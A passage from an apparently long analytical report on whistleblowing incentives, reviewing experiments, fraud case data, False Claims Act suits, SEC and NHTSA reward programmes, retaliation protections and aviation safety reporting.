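| None | 33% | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Instruction to report | 55% | 47% | 41% | 76% |
| Reward of 10 points | 77% | 44% | 88% | 100% |
| Reward of 50 points | 89% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Fine of 10 points for silence | 91% | 87% | 93% | 93% |
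| Fine of 50 points for silence | 94% | 94% | 89% | 100% |

The players who gained are the most like insiders at a company that falsifies tests, because those insiders' wages come from the company's sales. These players rarely reported without an incentive, and they were the only group for whom the size of the reward seemed to matter. But each percentage for a single type of player is based on 15 to 18 people.

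Fines worked better than rewards, which fits the common finding that people dislike losing money more than they like gaining it. But fines work in the game because the program can identify who stayed silent. A regulator that could identify the silent witnesses to a forged test would probably already know about the forgery. Schmolke and Utikal make a similar point and conclude that rewards look better where the authority lacks information.

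A fine for silence would also make it harder to report late, because the engineer in the earlier model would face more liability for every month she stayed silent, even if she signed no more unsound documents. Lawmakers could avoid this by waiving the fine for anyone who reports before an investigation starts.

The bare instruction raised reporting from 33% to 55%, although no money depended on it and nobody could have found out who had disobeyed. A company could put the same instruction in its employment contracts at almost no cost, but the effect would probably be weaker if employees suspected that their managers didn't mean it.

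Whether rewards deter wrongdoing is less clear. With the large reward, six of the 18 players who could choose the unequal split did so, compared with one of 17 with no incentive. The difference is of borderline statistical significance. Perhaps some broke the rule so that another player could collect the reward. Butler and colleagues saw slightly less lawbreaking when they offered rewards, but that difference could also easily be due to chance.

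Schmolke and Utikal ran a second experiment, with 364 participants, to test whether it matters how the wrongdoing affects the authority. Of the players who lost from the unequal split, 76% were willing to report it to an authority who had also lost, compared with 44% for an unaffected authority and 41% for one who had gained. They were right to be wary of an authority who had gained, because she took an average of eight points from the wrongdoer, while an unaffected authority took 62 and one who had lost took 73.

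An engineer who reports a false test internally often has to tell someone whose bonus depends on the product, and so may see little point in an internal hotline. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory test of internal systems where punishment is mild and hesitant. In a survey experiment by Gao and colleagues, summarised by Schmolke and Utikal, people were more willing to report to an external authority than to an internal one.

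### Whether money displaces moral motives

Paying people for something they would have done out of duty can make them less willing to do it. Economists call this crowding out. In the basic inequality, offering a reward lowers *m*. If *m* falls by more than the reward is worth to the insider, she becomes less likely to report. Small rewards are the riskiest, because they may weaken the sense of duty while adding little incentive.

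Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The Incentives Matrix*, ran a survey experiment with a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees. Everyone read about an employee who discovers fraud by her employer. The researchers varied whether the law protected her, offered her a small or large reward, required her to report, or fined her for silence. Participants then said whether they would report the fraud and whether they thought others would.

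People with a strong inner motive to report gave much the same answers whatever the law was. People with a weak motive were most willing to report when the law offered a large reward or threatened a fine. Feldman and Lobel concluded that offering money would sometimes reduce reporting. However, according to Schmolke and Utikal, the differences between the legal conditions were rather small and gave no clear guide to policy. The answers were also only predictions, and people probably overstated their own willingness to report, since they expected to report more often than others would.

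Schmolke and Utikal's own results suggest the opposite, since a reward of ten points more than doubled the share of people willing to report. But reporting cost six points, and the reward in Butler and colleagues' game was also larger than the cost of reporting. Neither experiment tested a reward smaller than the reporter's losses, though many real whistleblowers could expect one. Schmolke and Utikal acknowledge that a lower reward might still do harm.

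Butler and colleagues tested whether money weakened the desire for public approval and found no sign that it did. Oddly, the reward had no effect when the public knew about the harm but could not send faces: 23% of employees were willing to report without it and 21% with it. One explanation they suggest is that knowing about the victims gave employees a moral motive, which the money then displaced. The two versions had only 46 employees combined, so chance is also a reasonable explanation.

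The best evidence for crowding out comes from an experiment outside the laboratory. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin (2021) asked 2,040 employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. He offered some of them money for reporting an absence. Separately, he gave some of them examples of the penalties that absent colleagues might face, and promised others that he would not pass their reports to the government.

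When reports could lead to penalties, 15% of employees reported a colleague's absence if offered no reward, compared with 10% if offered one. When reports had no consequences, the reward doubled reporting from 6% to 12%. In a later version of *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin explains this pattern as a moral aversion to being paid for harming others. His explanation fits the results well, because the same reward increased reporting when employees could earn it without harming a colleague.

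Fiorin's results conflict with the laboratory results. The students in California reported a manager, who lost $7, while Fiorin's participants, who were Afghan employees, reported colleagues of their own rank, who could have lost far more.

If that difference explains the conflict, rewards should work better when the report is about a company than when it is about one technician. A reward paid from a corporate penalty looks like payment for protecting patients or drivers, while a reward for naming the person who altered a spreadsheet looks more like payment for getting a colleague dismissed. But an insider often can't report the company without exposing a colleague, especially in a small team. An experiment could test the prediction by offering the same reward for both kinds of report.

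### Protection and false reports

In the games so far, a manager could not punish an employee who reported him, and an employee could not collect a reward for accusing an innocent manager. The games therefore can't show whether money attracts false accusations. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) allowed both retaliation and false reports in *Whistleblower Protection*, but they studied protection instead of rewards. They recruited 648 students at the University of Hamburg, 240 of whom took part in the main comparison.

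The students played 30 rounds in groups made up of an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party. The employer could gain 50 points by breaking a law that protected the third party, but was fined 60 points if the prosecutor investigated. The employee could ask for an investigation whether or not the employer had broken the law. The prosecutor saw only the request, and lost points by investigating an innocent employer. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, who then earned nothing for the round.

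About half the employees were less productive than the replacement the employer would get by dismissing them. Without protection, employers dismissed nearly all of these employees, whether or not they had reported anything. Employers also dismissed 30% of the more productive employees who had reported, although this cost them money. With protection, an employer could not dismiss anyone who had asked for an investigation, so a false report could save an unproductive employee's job.

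| | Without protection | With protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less productive employees reporting a real offence | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees reporting a real offence | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees making a false report | 23% | 81% |
| More productive employees making a false report | 14% | 38% |
| Prosecutors investigating after a report | 93% | 65% |
| Employers of less productive employees breaking the law | 38% | 39% |
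| Employers of more productive employees breaking the law | 42% | 56% |

Protection therefore had both the effect its supporters hope for and the one its critics fear. These rates imply that about 71% of reports were true without protection and about 57% with it. Given the points at stake, investigating was worthwhile for the prosecutor only if the chance of an offence was above two-thirds, so a typical report was just worth investigating without protection but not with it.

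The same rates imply that the chance of catching an employer who broke the law fell from about 71% to 61%, even though employees reported more offences. The researchers had predicted from their model that protection would improve both detection and deterrence, but neither improved. Breaking the law gained an employer 50 points and carried a 61% chance of losing 60, so it was profitable on average.

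This result doesn't seem to depend on the strong reason to lie that the game gives unproductive employees. Mechtenberg and colleagues also ran versions in which employers had no productivity-based reason to dismiss employees, and the main effects were similar. Some students also made false reports when it could not help them. Without protection, at least 14% of employees accused an employer they knew to be innocent, a few perhaps out of carelessness or spite. Real employees would have to put their names to the accusation and answer questions about it, which should discourage many of them.

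The legal test for protection may make a difference. In a 2017 version of the study, the researchers compared "belief-based" protection, which is easy to obtain, with stricter "fact-based" protection. Belief-based protection led to more reports, both true and false, and the false ones made prosecutors less willing to investigate. Fact-based protection reduced these problems. In a 2018 version, the researchers still blamed false reports for the failure to improve deterrence. By 2020, after examining two more versions of the game, they had concluded that false reports could not fully explain why prosecutors became less responsive. Some prosecutors may have distrusted anyone who stood to benefit from reporting.

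Despite these results, a fact-based test looks like a poor choice for safety evidence. The students knew for certain whether the employer had broken the law, so an honest employee risked nothing under a stricter test. An engineer who notices that some raw files are missing can't tell whether an investigation will prove her right, and she may well keep quiet if an innocent explanation would end her protection. A better rule would protect people who make honest mistakes and punish only those who make accusations they know to be false, although courts would then have to work out what each person knew.

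### Groups that shun people who report

Colleagues may still be unfriendly to a whistleblower even if the employer promises not to dismiss anyone. In *Nobody Likes a Rat* (2013), Ernesto Reuben and Matthew Stephenson studied teams whose members could lie for money and report each other's lies. A report led to a penalty for the whole group, as Butler and colleagues explain in a January 2017 draft.

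In fixed groups, enough people reported lies to make lying unprofitable. When groups could choose their own members, they tended to shun people who had reported lies, and reporting became less common. Even groups in which nobody lied avoided people who had reported. This allowed groups to form in which lying was widespread and nobody reported it.

This result is worrying for companies where teams choose their own recruits. A team that falsifies tests does not need to threaten anyone if it can avoid hiring people who might object. Such screening is also hard to prevent by law, because candidates seldom learn why a team rejected them. If honest teams avoid known whistleblowers too, a person who reports wrongdoing may have trouble finding work even at honest companies.

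Schmolke and Utikal describe a study by Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young in which people who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report unethical behaviour. Getting people to endorse fairness also increased their willingness to report. Butler and colleagues cite a study by Jeffrey Carpenter and colleagues, which found that profit sharing can encourage workers to report colleagues who shirk. Profit sharing would probably discourage reports of false safety evidence, however, because shirking costs everyone money, while a falsified test may raise everyone's bonus, at least until someone discovers it.

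### What the games leave out

The games remove most of the doubts that real witnesses describe. In the 2010 federal survey, the most common worry about reporting was not having enough proof, whereas the employees in these experiments always know what the manager did. The students in California also knew that a report would lead to a penalty, so they had no reason to worry that it would be ignored. Rewards should therefore look more effective in that game than they would in an organisation where *q*, the chance that a report leads to a sanction, is 10%.

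Silence among colleagues is also hard to study in these experiments. Butler and colleagues, and Schmolke and Utikal, counted only one randomly selected player's decision so that nobody could leave the report to someone else. According to Schmolke and Utikal, the experiments and surveys that do vary the number of witnesses have given mixed results. The main prediction of the volunteer's dilemma therefore remains unsettled.

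There is also little evidence on anonymity. In some versions of the California experiment, employees could avoid the public's judgement, but that is different from hiding from a manager. In the Hamburg game, the employer always learned who had reported him. Findings on gender conflict, as Schmolke and Utikal found that men were more willing to report, while Feldman and Lobel found that women were.

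Nearly all the laboratory players were students, and the sums were tiny. Following one's conscience is easier when it costs only 30 cents, so the games may exaggerate how often people report for moral reasons. On the other hand, a $5 reward is a poor guide to how people would respond to $10 million. In Hamburg, a dismissed employee lost less than €3 and began the next round with a clean record.

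## Enforcement and company records on rewards, retaliation and share options

Unlike the laboratory games, court files and fraud cases show what people did when they stood to lose a career or gain millions of dollars. Researchers cannot randomly assign rewards to real companies, so they compare industries, courts and states where the incentives happened to differ. Most of these records concern financial fraud, and only the evidence on workplace complaints and car recalls directly concerns safety.

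### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best-known evidence on who exposes corporate fraud comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Dyck, Morse and Zingales collected 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets. Their other exclusions included suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. The frauds remain alleged because the companies settled, almost always without admitting wrongdoing. Some companies may have been negligent or mistaken rather than fraudulent.

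In an October 2009 version of their paper, Dyck and colleagues describe how they worked out who exposed each fraud. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought the fraud to light. This was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the media made famous. A research assistant and at least one of the three researchers coded each case separately, and the researchers recoded every case a year later. Share prices fell by an average of about 20% in the two days around the date they chose, which suggests that they usually found the right event.

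The company's own managers or board revealed 64 of the frauds. The table shows who revealed the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who bet on a fall in the share price) | 22 | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% |
| Journalists | 20 | 13% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
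| US Securities and Exchange Commission | 10 | 7% |
| Customers, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 17 | 11% |

Employees exposed only 12% of all 216 cases, although people often quote the 17% as their share of that total. A 2007 version by Dyck and colleagues put the employees' share at 19%. All these figures probably understate employees' contribution, because a case that began with an employee's secret tip to a reporter would appear in the table under journalists.

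The October 2009 version also describes what happened to the employees in 27 cases. In ten of them (37%) the whistleblower stayed anonymous, although the introduction gives 45%. In 82% of the other 17, the whistleblower reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having to accept significantly different duties. That is only 14 cases, and one executive, Donald McLendon, accounts for more than one of the 17. The 17% figure and the 82% figure also seem to be in the published article, since Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, quote both from it.

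One of the 17 concerned safety. George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, came across misconduct while trying to maintain safety standards. His colleagues turned against him, and he later said he would not do it again.

Companies often pay outside evaluators of safety tests, as they do auditors, so the figures on auditors may indicate how companies would treat these evaluators. Of the 16 auditors who exposed a client's fraud, half lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came to light in some other way. Exposing a fraud did not measurably help auditors win new clients. But auditors exposed 24% of the frauds that ended after July 2002, compared with 6% of earlier ones. New rules had by then given them more responsibility for finding fraud and made them less dependent on their clients' managers, so a stronger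 duty may have outweighed the commercial risk.

### The health-care comparison

In most industries at that time, an insider had almost no lawful way to earn money by exposing a fraud. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried several ways to do so. He began to bet against the company's shares, then stopped when he realised he was breaking insider-trading rules. He offered his information to a short seller, a lawyer, a newspaper and the government, but earned only a small consulting contract from the lawyer.

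Health care differs from other industries because the US government pays many of the bills, so an employee who exposes false billing can earn a reward by bringing a qui tam suit. If rewards matter, employees should expose a larger share of frauds in health care than elsewhere. In the 2009 versions, employees exposed 7 of 17 frauds in health care (41%) and 19 of 135 in other industries (14%). The abstract of the published article keeps the conclusion that monetary incentives help explain why employees blow the whistle.

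To check other explanations for the health-care gap, Dyck and colleagues tested in a September 2009 version of their paper whether employees report more in regulated industries generally, perhaps because they feel more strongly about harm there, and found no sign of it. The gap also remained after they allowed for how many layers of management an industry typically has, since employees in a flat organisation may see more of what executives do.

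The comparison is still not a clean test of rewards, partly because the numbers are small. If two of the seven health-care frauds had come to light another way, the share would be 29% and the gap would no longer be statistically significant at the 5% level.

A more serious problem is that some of the seven whistleblowers seem not to have used the reward. Judging by the companies' names and the researchers' definition of health care, the seven cases are probably Apria, Columbia/HCA, HealthSouth, Olsten, PhyCor, Quorum and Tenet. The researchers list qui tam suits at only four of these. Weston Smith, a vice-president at HealthSouth, seems to have come forward to limit his own legal liability, and was still sentenced to 27 months in prison. At PhyCor, doctors wanted better working conditions. Without the three cases with no recorded qui tam suit, the health-care share would be much closer to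 the 14% elsewhere.

Health care also differs from other industries in ways that the researchers did not measure. Doctors and nurses have professional duties to patients and licences they could lose, and many people handle a hospital's bills. But defence companies also sell to the government, so some employees in the comparison group could have earned a reward too, which would hide an effect of rewards.

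Rewards seem to have made a few people very rich. The three qui tam rewards in the sample that had been paid were $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, an average of $46.7 million, though the table of cases lists McLendon beside both $35 million rewards. Jim Alderson of Quorum received the $70 million. He lost his job and lived in five different towns over the next ten years.

### Court rulings that raised the reward

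Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, when suppliers were cheating the Union Army, and strengthened it in 1986. The Act applies to false claims for payment from the federal government, so it covers false safety evidence only where the government pays for the product. Thakur earned his reward because the government had paid for Ranbaxy's medicines, but it does not pay for most family cars. Private citizens filed 12,643 suits under the Act between 1987 and 2018 and earned more than $7 billion in rewards. In the year to September 2024 they filed 979, a record at the time, according to the Department of Justice.

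A suit starts in secret, "under seal". The Department of Justice investigates, usually for about two years, then decides whether to join. It joins about a quarter of suits, and the whistleblower can continue alone with the rest. The reward is 15% to 25% of the recovery if the government joins and 25% to 30% if it doesn't. The court can dismiss the case if the whistleblower discusses it publicly while it is under seal. That rule makes sense for overbilling but works poorly for a dangerous drug, because patients may keep taking the drug for two years while the whistleblower says nothing in public.

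Dey and colleagues used the structure of the US courts to measure what larger rewards do. The 94 federal district courts belong to 12 circuits, and each circuit's appeals court binds only the district courts below it. When an appeals court made suing more lucrative, potential whistleblowers in that circuit gained a larger incentive and those elsewhere did not. The researchers compared the change in the affected districts with the change in the others over the same years, using 5,138 suits filed between 1994 and 2012. They relied on three rulings:

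| Appeals court and year | Ruling | Why it made suing more attractive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ninth Circuit, 1994 | The government cannot block a settlement in a suit it has not joined | The company can pay more in return for a broader release from liability |
| Eighth Circuit, 2002 | Damages can exceed the amount in the original complaint | The whistleblower can raise the claim as evidence emerges |
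| Seventh Circuit, 2007 | Penalties can greatly exceed the damages | The whistleblower receives a share of a larger total |

After these rulings, the affected districts received 6.9% more suits. The average district received about three a year, so this is perhaps one extra suit per district every four or five years. The Department of Justice spent 36.5% longer investigating each suit. The share of suits it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3%, which seems to mean percentage points. The settlement rate had been about 18.5%.

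These results are better evidence than the health-care comparison, because they come from the same districts before and after the change and whistleblowers did not choose the rulings. Whistleblowers could choose where to sue if the company operated in several places, but the researchers found no drop in suits elsewhere.

The 1994 ruling is a problem for the findings on quality, though. Once the government could no longer block settlements in suits it hadn't joined, it had a new reason to join suits in that circuit, to stop the two sides from making a deal at its expense. Suits that the government joins are much more likely to settle. Part of the rise in both joining and settlement could therefore reflect a change in the government's behaviour rather than better information from whistleblowers. The researchers checked for this by looking at suits that the government files on its own, and found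 smaller effects there. But the government already controls the settlement of its own suits, so that check would probably not detect the change.

### Meritless claims and bypassed managers

The extra suits that larger rewards brought in after these rulings were apparently no worse than the rest. The settlement rate did not fall, and the government did not drop more cases quickly. Both should have happened if the rulings had attracted meritless claims, as critics of rewards would expect.

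However, fewer than 30% of the suits whose court papers the researchers obtained ended in a settlement. The researchers suggest that most of the others lacked merit or strong enough evidence. A critic could accept all the study's numbers and still object that the programme as a whole wastes a lot of time, though a supporter could answer that an insider with a true suspicion often can't prove it.

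Dyck and colleagues also argue that rewards do not encourage meritless suits. They found that courts dismissed, or companies cheaply settled, a smaller share of suits in health care than in other industries. The share in health care was 13 of 30 by their counts (43%, although the table prints 36.7%), against 58% elsewhere. But shareholders brought these suits, and shareholders earn no reward under the False Claims Act, so the comparison is weak evidence about false reports by employees.

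Another objection is that rewards lead employees to go straight to the government when their company could have fixed the problem sooner. In Iwasaki's model, a large enough external reward has this effect, but Dey and colleagues found no sign of it. Their estimate of the change in the share of whistleblowers who first reported internally ranges from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.3. This rules out a large shift, at least for reward changes of the size they studied.

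A little over half of the employees who sued said they had first reported internally, mostly to their direct supervisor or to top management. Their suits settled slightly less often than those of employees who went straight to court (about 25% against 30%), so going outside first was not a sign of a weak case. But the court papers cover only disputes that reached court. They leave out employees whose managers fixed the problem, and employees who would have told their managers if a lawyer had not mentioned the reward and advised them to keep quiet.

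How companies responded to the internal reports may matter more. According to the whistleblowers, the company ignored the report in 60% of cases, tried to cover up the problem in 10%, and opened an investigation in only 6%. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and companies that responded well were probably sued less often. Still, the claims resemble what happened at Ranbaxy and Theranos. A company loses little when an employee bypasses a manager who would ignore the report or cover up the problem.

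### Careers and income after a suit

About 80% of the employees who had reported internally and then sued described retaliation. That is close to the 82% in the famous fraud cases, but it includes milder treatment. In this larger group, 37% said the company had fired them, 7% left, 6% were demoted and 2.5% were suspended. The rest mainly described harassment or threats.

The researchers traced the later careers of 89 whistleblowers from listed companies through a professional networking site. On average, they spent 1.1 years between jobs. The next job was better than the old one for 31%, equivalent for 21% and worse for 10%, while another 21% became self-employed. The latest job, eight years after the suit on average, was at least as good as the lost one for 58%. People whose careers collapsed may not keep an online profile, so these figures probably overstate how well whistleblowers fared.

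Public records are less prone to that problem. The researchers compared the income, debts and divorces of up to 1,168 whistleblowers with those of colleagues of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs. The whistleblowers' annual income was $5,500 to $6,500 (7.3% to 8.6%) lower, even ten years later. They were more likely to face court judgments over debts at first, but no more likely to go bankrupt or divorce.

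The income figure is based on the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived, because the researchers could not see individual salaries. A whistleblower who took a large pay cut but stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing, so the true loss is probably larger.

The researchers compared this loss with an expected reward of about $140,000, which they calculated by multiplying an 18.5% chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20% share for the whistleblower. If an employee earning $50,600, roughly the median at listed companies, spends 1.1 years out of work, she loses about $56,000 in pay. If she then earns $6,500 less each year, her total loss reaches about $121,000 after ten years back at work and $186,000 after twenty. The expected reward therefore roughly covers the average loss in earnings for an ordinary employee.

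The average could also be much higher than $140,000. Elsewhere the researchers put the average settlement in employees' suits at about $15 million and the share of suits that settle at a quarter or more, which would make the expected reward at least $750,000. The difference probably comes from how they average over courts and years. Either way, a few huge settlements dominate the figure. Most people who sue receive nothing, and the rest wait four years on average.

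The complaint that rewards overpay seems fair for some individuals, since $70 million is far more than anyone needs to make up for a lost career. But the typical whistleblower is not overpaid, and a cautious person would value a small chance of a fortune at much less than the average payout. A programme that took some money from the largest awards and used it to cover lost wages would probably persuade more people to come forward at the same cost. Bankhead (2010) reports that Kesselheim and his colleagues concluded from their interviews with drug-company whistleblowers that easing the hardships of people who sue might encourage responsible whistleblowing.

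The loss in these records is also much smaller than the $1.5 million that the engineer in the basic model expected to lose. About 59% of the employees' suits came from rank-and-file staff and only 4% from senior executives. Dey and colleagues suspect that the expected reward is too small to persuade senior managers to sue. The 4% is not strong evidence for this, because any company has few senior managers, but the arithmetic supports it. If the reward depends on the fraud and not on the reporter's salary, it offsets a smaller share of the loss for people who have more to lose.

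### What the suits save

A whistleblower programme can also prevent wrongdoing by other companies, which settlement counts don't measure. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, estimated this effect for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people over 65 and disabled people. He studied four groups of successful suits against hundreds of defendants in total. Each group concerned one kind of improper billing.

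For each group, he compared national spending on the suspect treatment with spending on a mix of similar treatments that the suits did not affect. He chose the mix so that spending on it followed the same path as the suspect spending before the suits. If the suspect spending fell below spending on the mix after the suits, he counted the gap as deterrence, after subtracting any extra spending on substitute treatments.

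The suits produced $1.9 billion in settlements. Leder-Luis estimates that they also reduced Medicare spending by $18.9 billion over the first five years after whistleblowers filed them. The federal government spent less than $108.5 million in 2018 on handling all such suits. Leder-Luis also checked, for one spinal procedure, whether the fall in spending meant that patients went without treatment they needed, and found no evidence of harm.

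These were some of the largest successful suits, so the average suit surely saves less. The ratio of savings to settlements also varied widely among the four groups. Leder-Luis measured what these suits achieved under the existing reward system, and did not estimate how many of the whistleblowers would have come forward without a reward.

The gap between savings and settlements also shows how poorly a share of the penalty reflects the value of a report. At a 20% share, the whistleblowers would have received $380 million, about 2% of the estimated savings. Leder-Luis points out that the system can also encourage too many suits, because whistleblowers do not pay the costs their suits impose on courts and accused companies. Because the costs he finds are low, too few suits seems to be the bigger worry in Medicare.

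This study would be hard to repeat for false safety evidence. Medicare records every payment, so researchers can see a sudden fall in suspicious bills. But if one carmaker is caught faking a crash test and this deters another, no record shows the tests that the second would otherwise have faked.

### Unemployment benefits and safety complaints

The closest evidence on safety reports concerns the cost of retaliation, not the size of the reward. US states set unemployment benefits and raise them at different times. A higher benefit makes losing a job less costly without changing how dangerous the workplace is. In a separate 2021 article, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that when benefits rose, employees filed more complaints about their workplaces with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety.

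In the basic inequality, a higher benefit lowers *L*, the loss from retaliation, and leaves the reward at zero. The result supports the prediction that people report more when they lose less from retaliation. It is a little surprising, because an extra $50 a week for 26 weeks, the usual maximum period in most states, is only $1,300. Workers who live from pay cheque to pay cheque may care more about getting through the first few months than about their lifetime earnings.

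The finding may not carry over to false safety evidence, which mostly endangers strangers rather than the person who reports it. Most states also cap unemployment benefits at several hundred dollars a week, which would make little difference to a well-paid engineer. Reducing her loss by a similar proportion would require replacing a good part of her salary while she looked for work.

The basic model also predicts that adding a dollar to the expected reward encourages reporting as much as taking a dollar off the expected cost of retaliation. The two studies can't settle this because one counts fraud lawsuits and the other counts complaints about hazards, and because the court rulings changed the expected reward by an unknown amount. A direct test would need both the reward and the cost of retaliation to vary for the same kind of report.

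### Protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Legal protection should also reduce the harm from retaliation, provided that employees can win their cases. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report certain kinds of fraud. An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to OSHA, which also handles workplace hazards, and then appeal to an administrative law judge.

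In a 2007 article, Richard Moberly analysed more than 700 decisions from the Act's first three years and found that employees won only 3.6% of the cases that OSHA decided and 6.5% of their appeals. Many lawyers had thought the Act's protection was among the strongest in the world. Moberly found that officials often rejected complaints on legal grounds, for example because the employee had missed the 90-day deadline or worked for a company that the Act did not cover. OSHA also seemed to demand more proof of retaliation than the law required.

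Some of the losing complaints were no doubt weak, and companies may have settled the strongest ones before a decision. But an employee deciding whether to report would mainly see the odds. Suppose the engineer expects to lose $1.5 million and a successful complaint would restore all of it. A 3.6% chance of success is worth $54,000 to her before she pays a lawyer. Congress extended the filing deadline to 180 days in 2010, which addressed one of the obstacles Moberly had identified.

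Dyck and colleagues found no effect of the Act on reporting. Employees exposed 18% of the frauds that ended before July 2002 (21 of 114) and 13% of those that ended later (5 of 38). The researchers suggest that job protection does little for an employee whose colleagues shun her, whose promotions stop, or whose employer goes bankrupt when the fraud comes out.

That fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because auditors exposed far more frauds after 2002, which lowers everyone else's share even if employees report just as often. Without auditors, the employees' share went from 20% to 17%, and five later cases are too few for that change to be meaningful. The data are equally consistent with protection that failed and protection that helped a little.

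### Share options and silence

A company that pays its staff in share options can make reporting more expensive for them without threatening anyone. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. An employee with options to buy 1,000 shares at $40 each could make $10,000 when the shares trade at $50. If she exposes a fraud and the share price falls by 20%, the average in the fraud cases above, the shares trade at $40 and she makes nothing. A colleague who owned the shares outright would lose only a fifth of their value.

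In a 2016 article, Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal studied whether companies use options in this way. They found that companies granted rank-and-file staff more options while misreporting their finances than comparable honest companies did, and more than they themselves granted in the years before and after. Among the misreporting companies, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid accusations from whistleblowers.

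This is what the model of bought silence predicts. Comparing each company with its own other years rules out the explanation that some companies are simply both generous and dishonest. However, false accounts also inflate the share price, and employees may be keener to accept options while the price is rising, so executives could grant more of them without considering whistleblowers. Researchers also cannot count the employees at these companies who knew about the fraud, so a lack of accusations may partly mean that fewer people knew.

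Even if no executive intended it, the options would still reduce the incentive to report. That matters for companies that pay a large part of salaries in equity, as many AI companies do. Dyck and colleagues grouped employees with large option holdings together with investors, and found no sign that having money at risk in a company made people more likely to expose its frauds. Some economists would expect such an effect, since people who own part of a company have a reason to watch over it.

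The effect of equity on whether an employee reports false safety evidence probably depends on timing. An employee who expects the truth to come out soon anyway may prefer that the company correct a test before launch, when the damage to the share price is small. Once the product is on sale and the company's value depends on it, she has more to lose by speaking up.

### Rewards for securities and vehicle-safety tips

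The False Claims Act pays people who sue, while other US programmes pay people for information and leave the legal work to an agency. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, runs the largest of these programmes. It pays rewards when a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million.

The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024 and awarded more than $255 million to 47 people, according to its report to Congress. It had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people since the programme began. More than 14,000 of the year's tips came from just two individuals. This is an extreme case of the flood of reports that Engstrom worried about, although tips from two people are easier to set aside than the same number from thousands of people. Even without those tips, the SEC received more than 200 for every person it paid, though most of the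 year's awards were for tips from earlier years.

These totals show that the programme is popular and pays rewards, but not how much fraud would have stayed hidden without it, because nobody can observe the same market without them.

The SEC's rules also address the worry that employees will bypass their managers. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her as having reported to it on the day of her internal report. Taking part in the company's own process can also increase her reward. Under the False Claims Act, by contrast, an employee who gives her manager time to respond risks losing the reward to a colleague who sues first.

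The closest existing model for rewarding safety information is in the car industry. Under a 2015 law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can pay employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealerships who provide original information about defects or rule violations, including violations of reporting rules, that are likely to cause death or serious injury. The reward is 10% to 30% of the penalties the government collects, if these exceed $1 million.

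Normally the employee must first report internally, if the company has a system that protects people who report. She can skip this step if she reasonably expects retaliation or reasonably believes that the company already knows. Those exceptions would have covered many insiders in the case histories. At Celotex, for example, the managers who would have received a complaint about the fire test had already seen the slides.

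The programme's first award went to Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai. In 2016 he gave NHTSA documents suggesting that the company was mishandling engine defects. Hyundai dismissed him that year and accused him of leaking trade secrets. In November 2020, Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties with a headline value of $210 million. NHTSA had concluded that the companies recalled 1.6 million vehicles too late and gave the agency inaccurate information about the recalls.

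A year later NHTSA awarded Kim more than $24 million, the maximum 30% of the $81 million that the companies had to pay at once. They could spend part of the rest of the $210 million on safety improvements, and NHTSA deferred the remainder. Kim had waited five years. At the 10% discount rate in the earlier example, the award was worth about $15 million at the start of that wait, which would still compensate most people for losing a career.

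NHTSA did not issue final rules for the programme until December 2024, nine years after the law passed. Until then, insiders trying to predict how the agency would judge a claim had little information besides the statute and Kim's case.

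## Reporting channels in aviation, nuclear power, health care and large companies

Rewards and legal protections are useful only if someone receives the report and acts on it. Aviation, nuclear power and England's National Health Service have channels for safety concerns, and many large companies run internal hotlines. The aviation channel is the most famous, but it is poorly suited to reports of falsified evidence.

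### Aviation's system for honest mistakes

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning pilots elsewhere.

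The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It decided that more people would report if their reports went to a body that could not punish them, so NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe what happens to a report:

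1. A pilot, mechanic, controller or anyone else fills in a form. One section, the identification strip, holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA stamps the date on the form, and two analysts read it within five working days. If the hazard is urgent, they send an alert without names to an organisation that can fix it.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify what happened.
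4. NASA returns the strip to the reporter and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything that could identify her or the people she mentioned.
5. The most useful reports go into a public database without names, and NASA destroys the originals.

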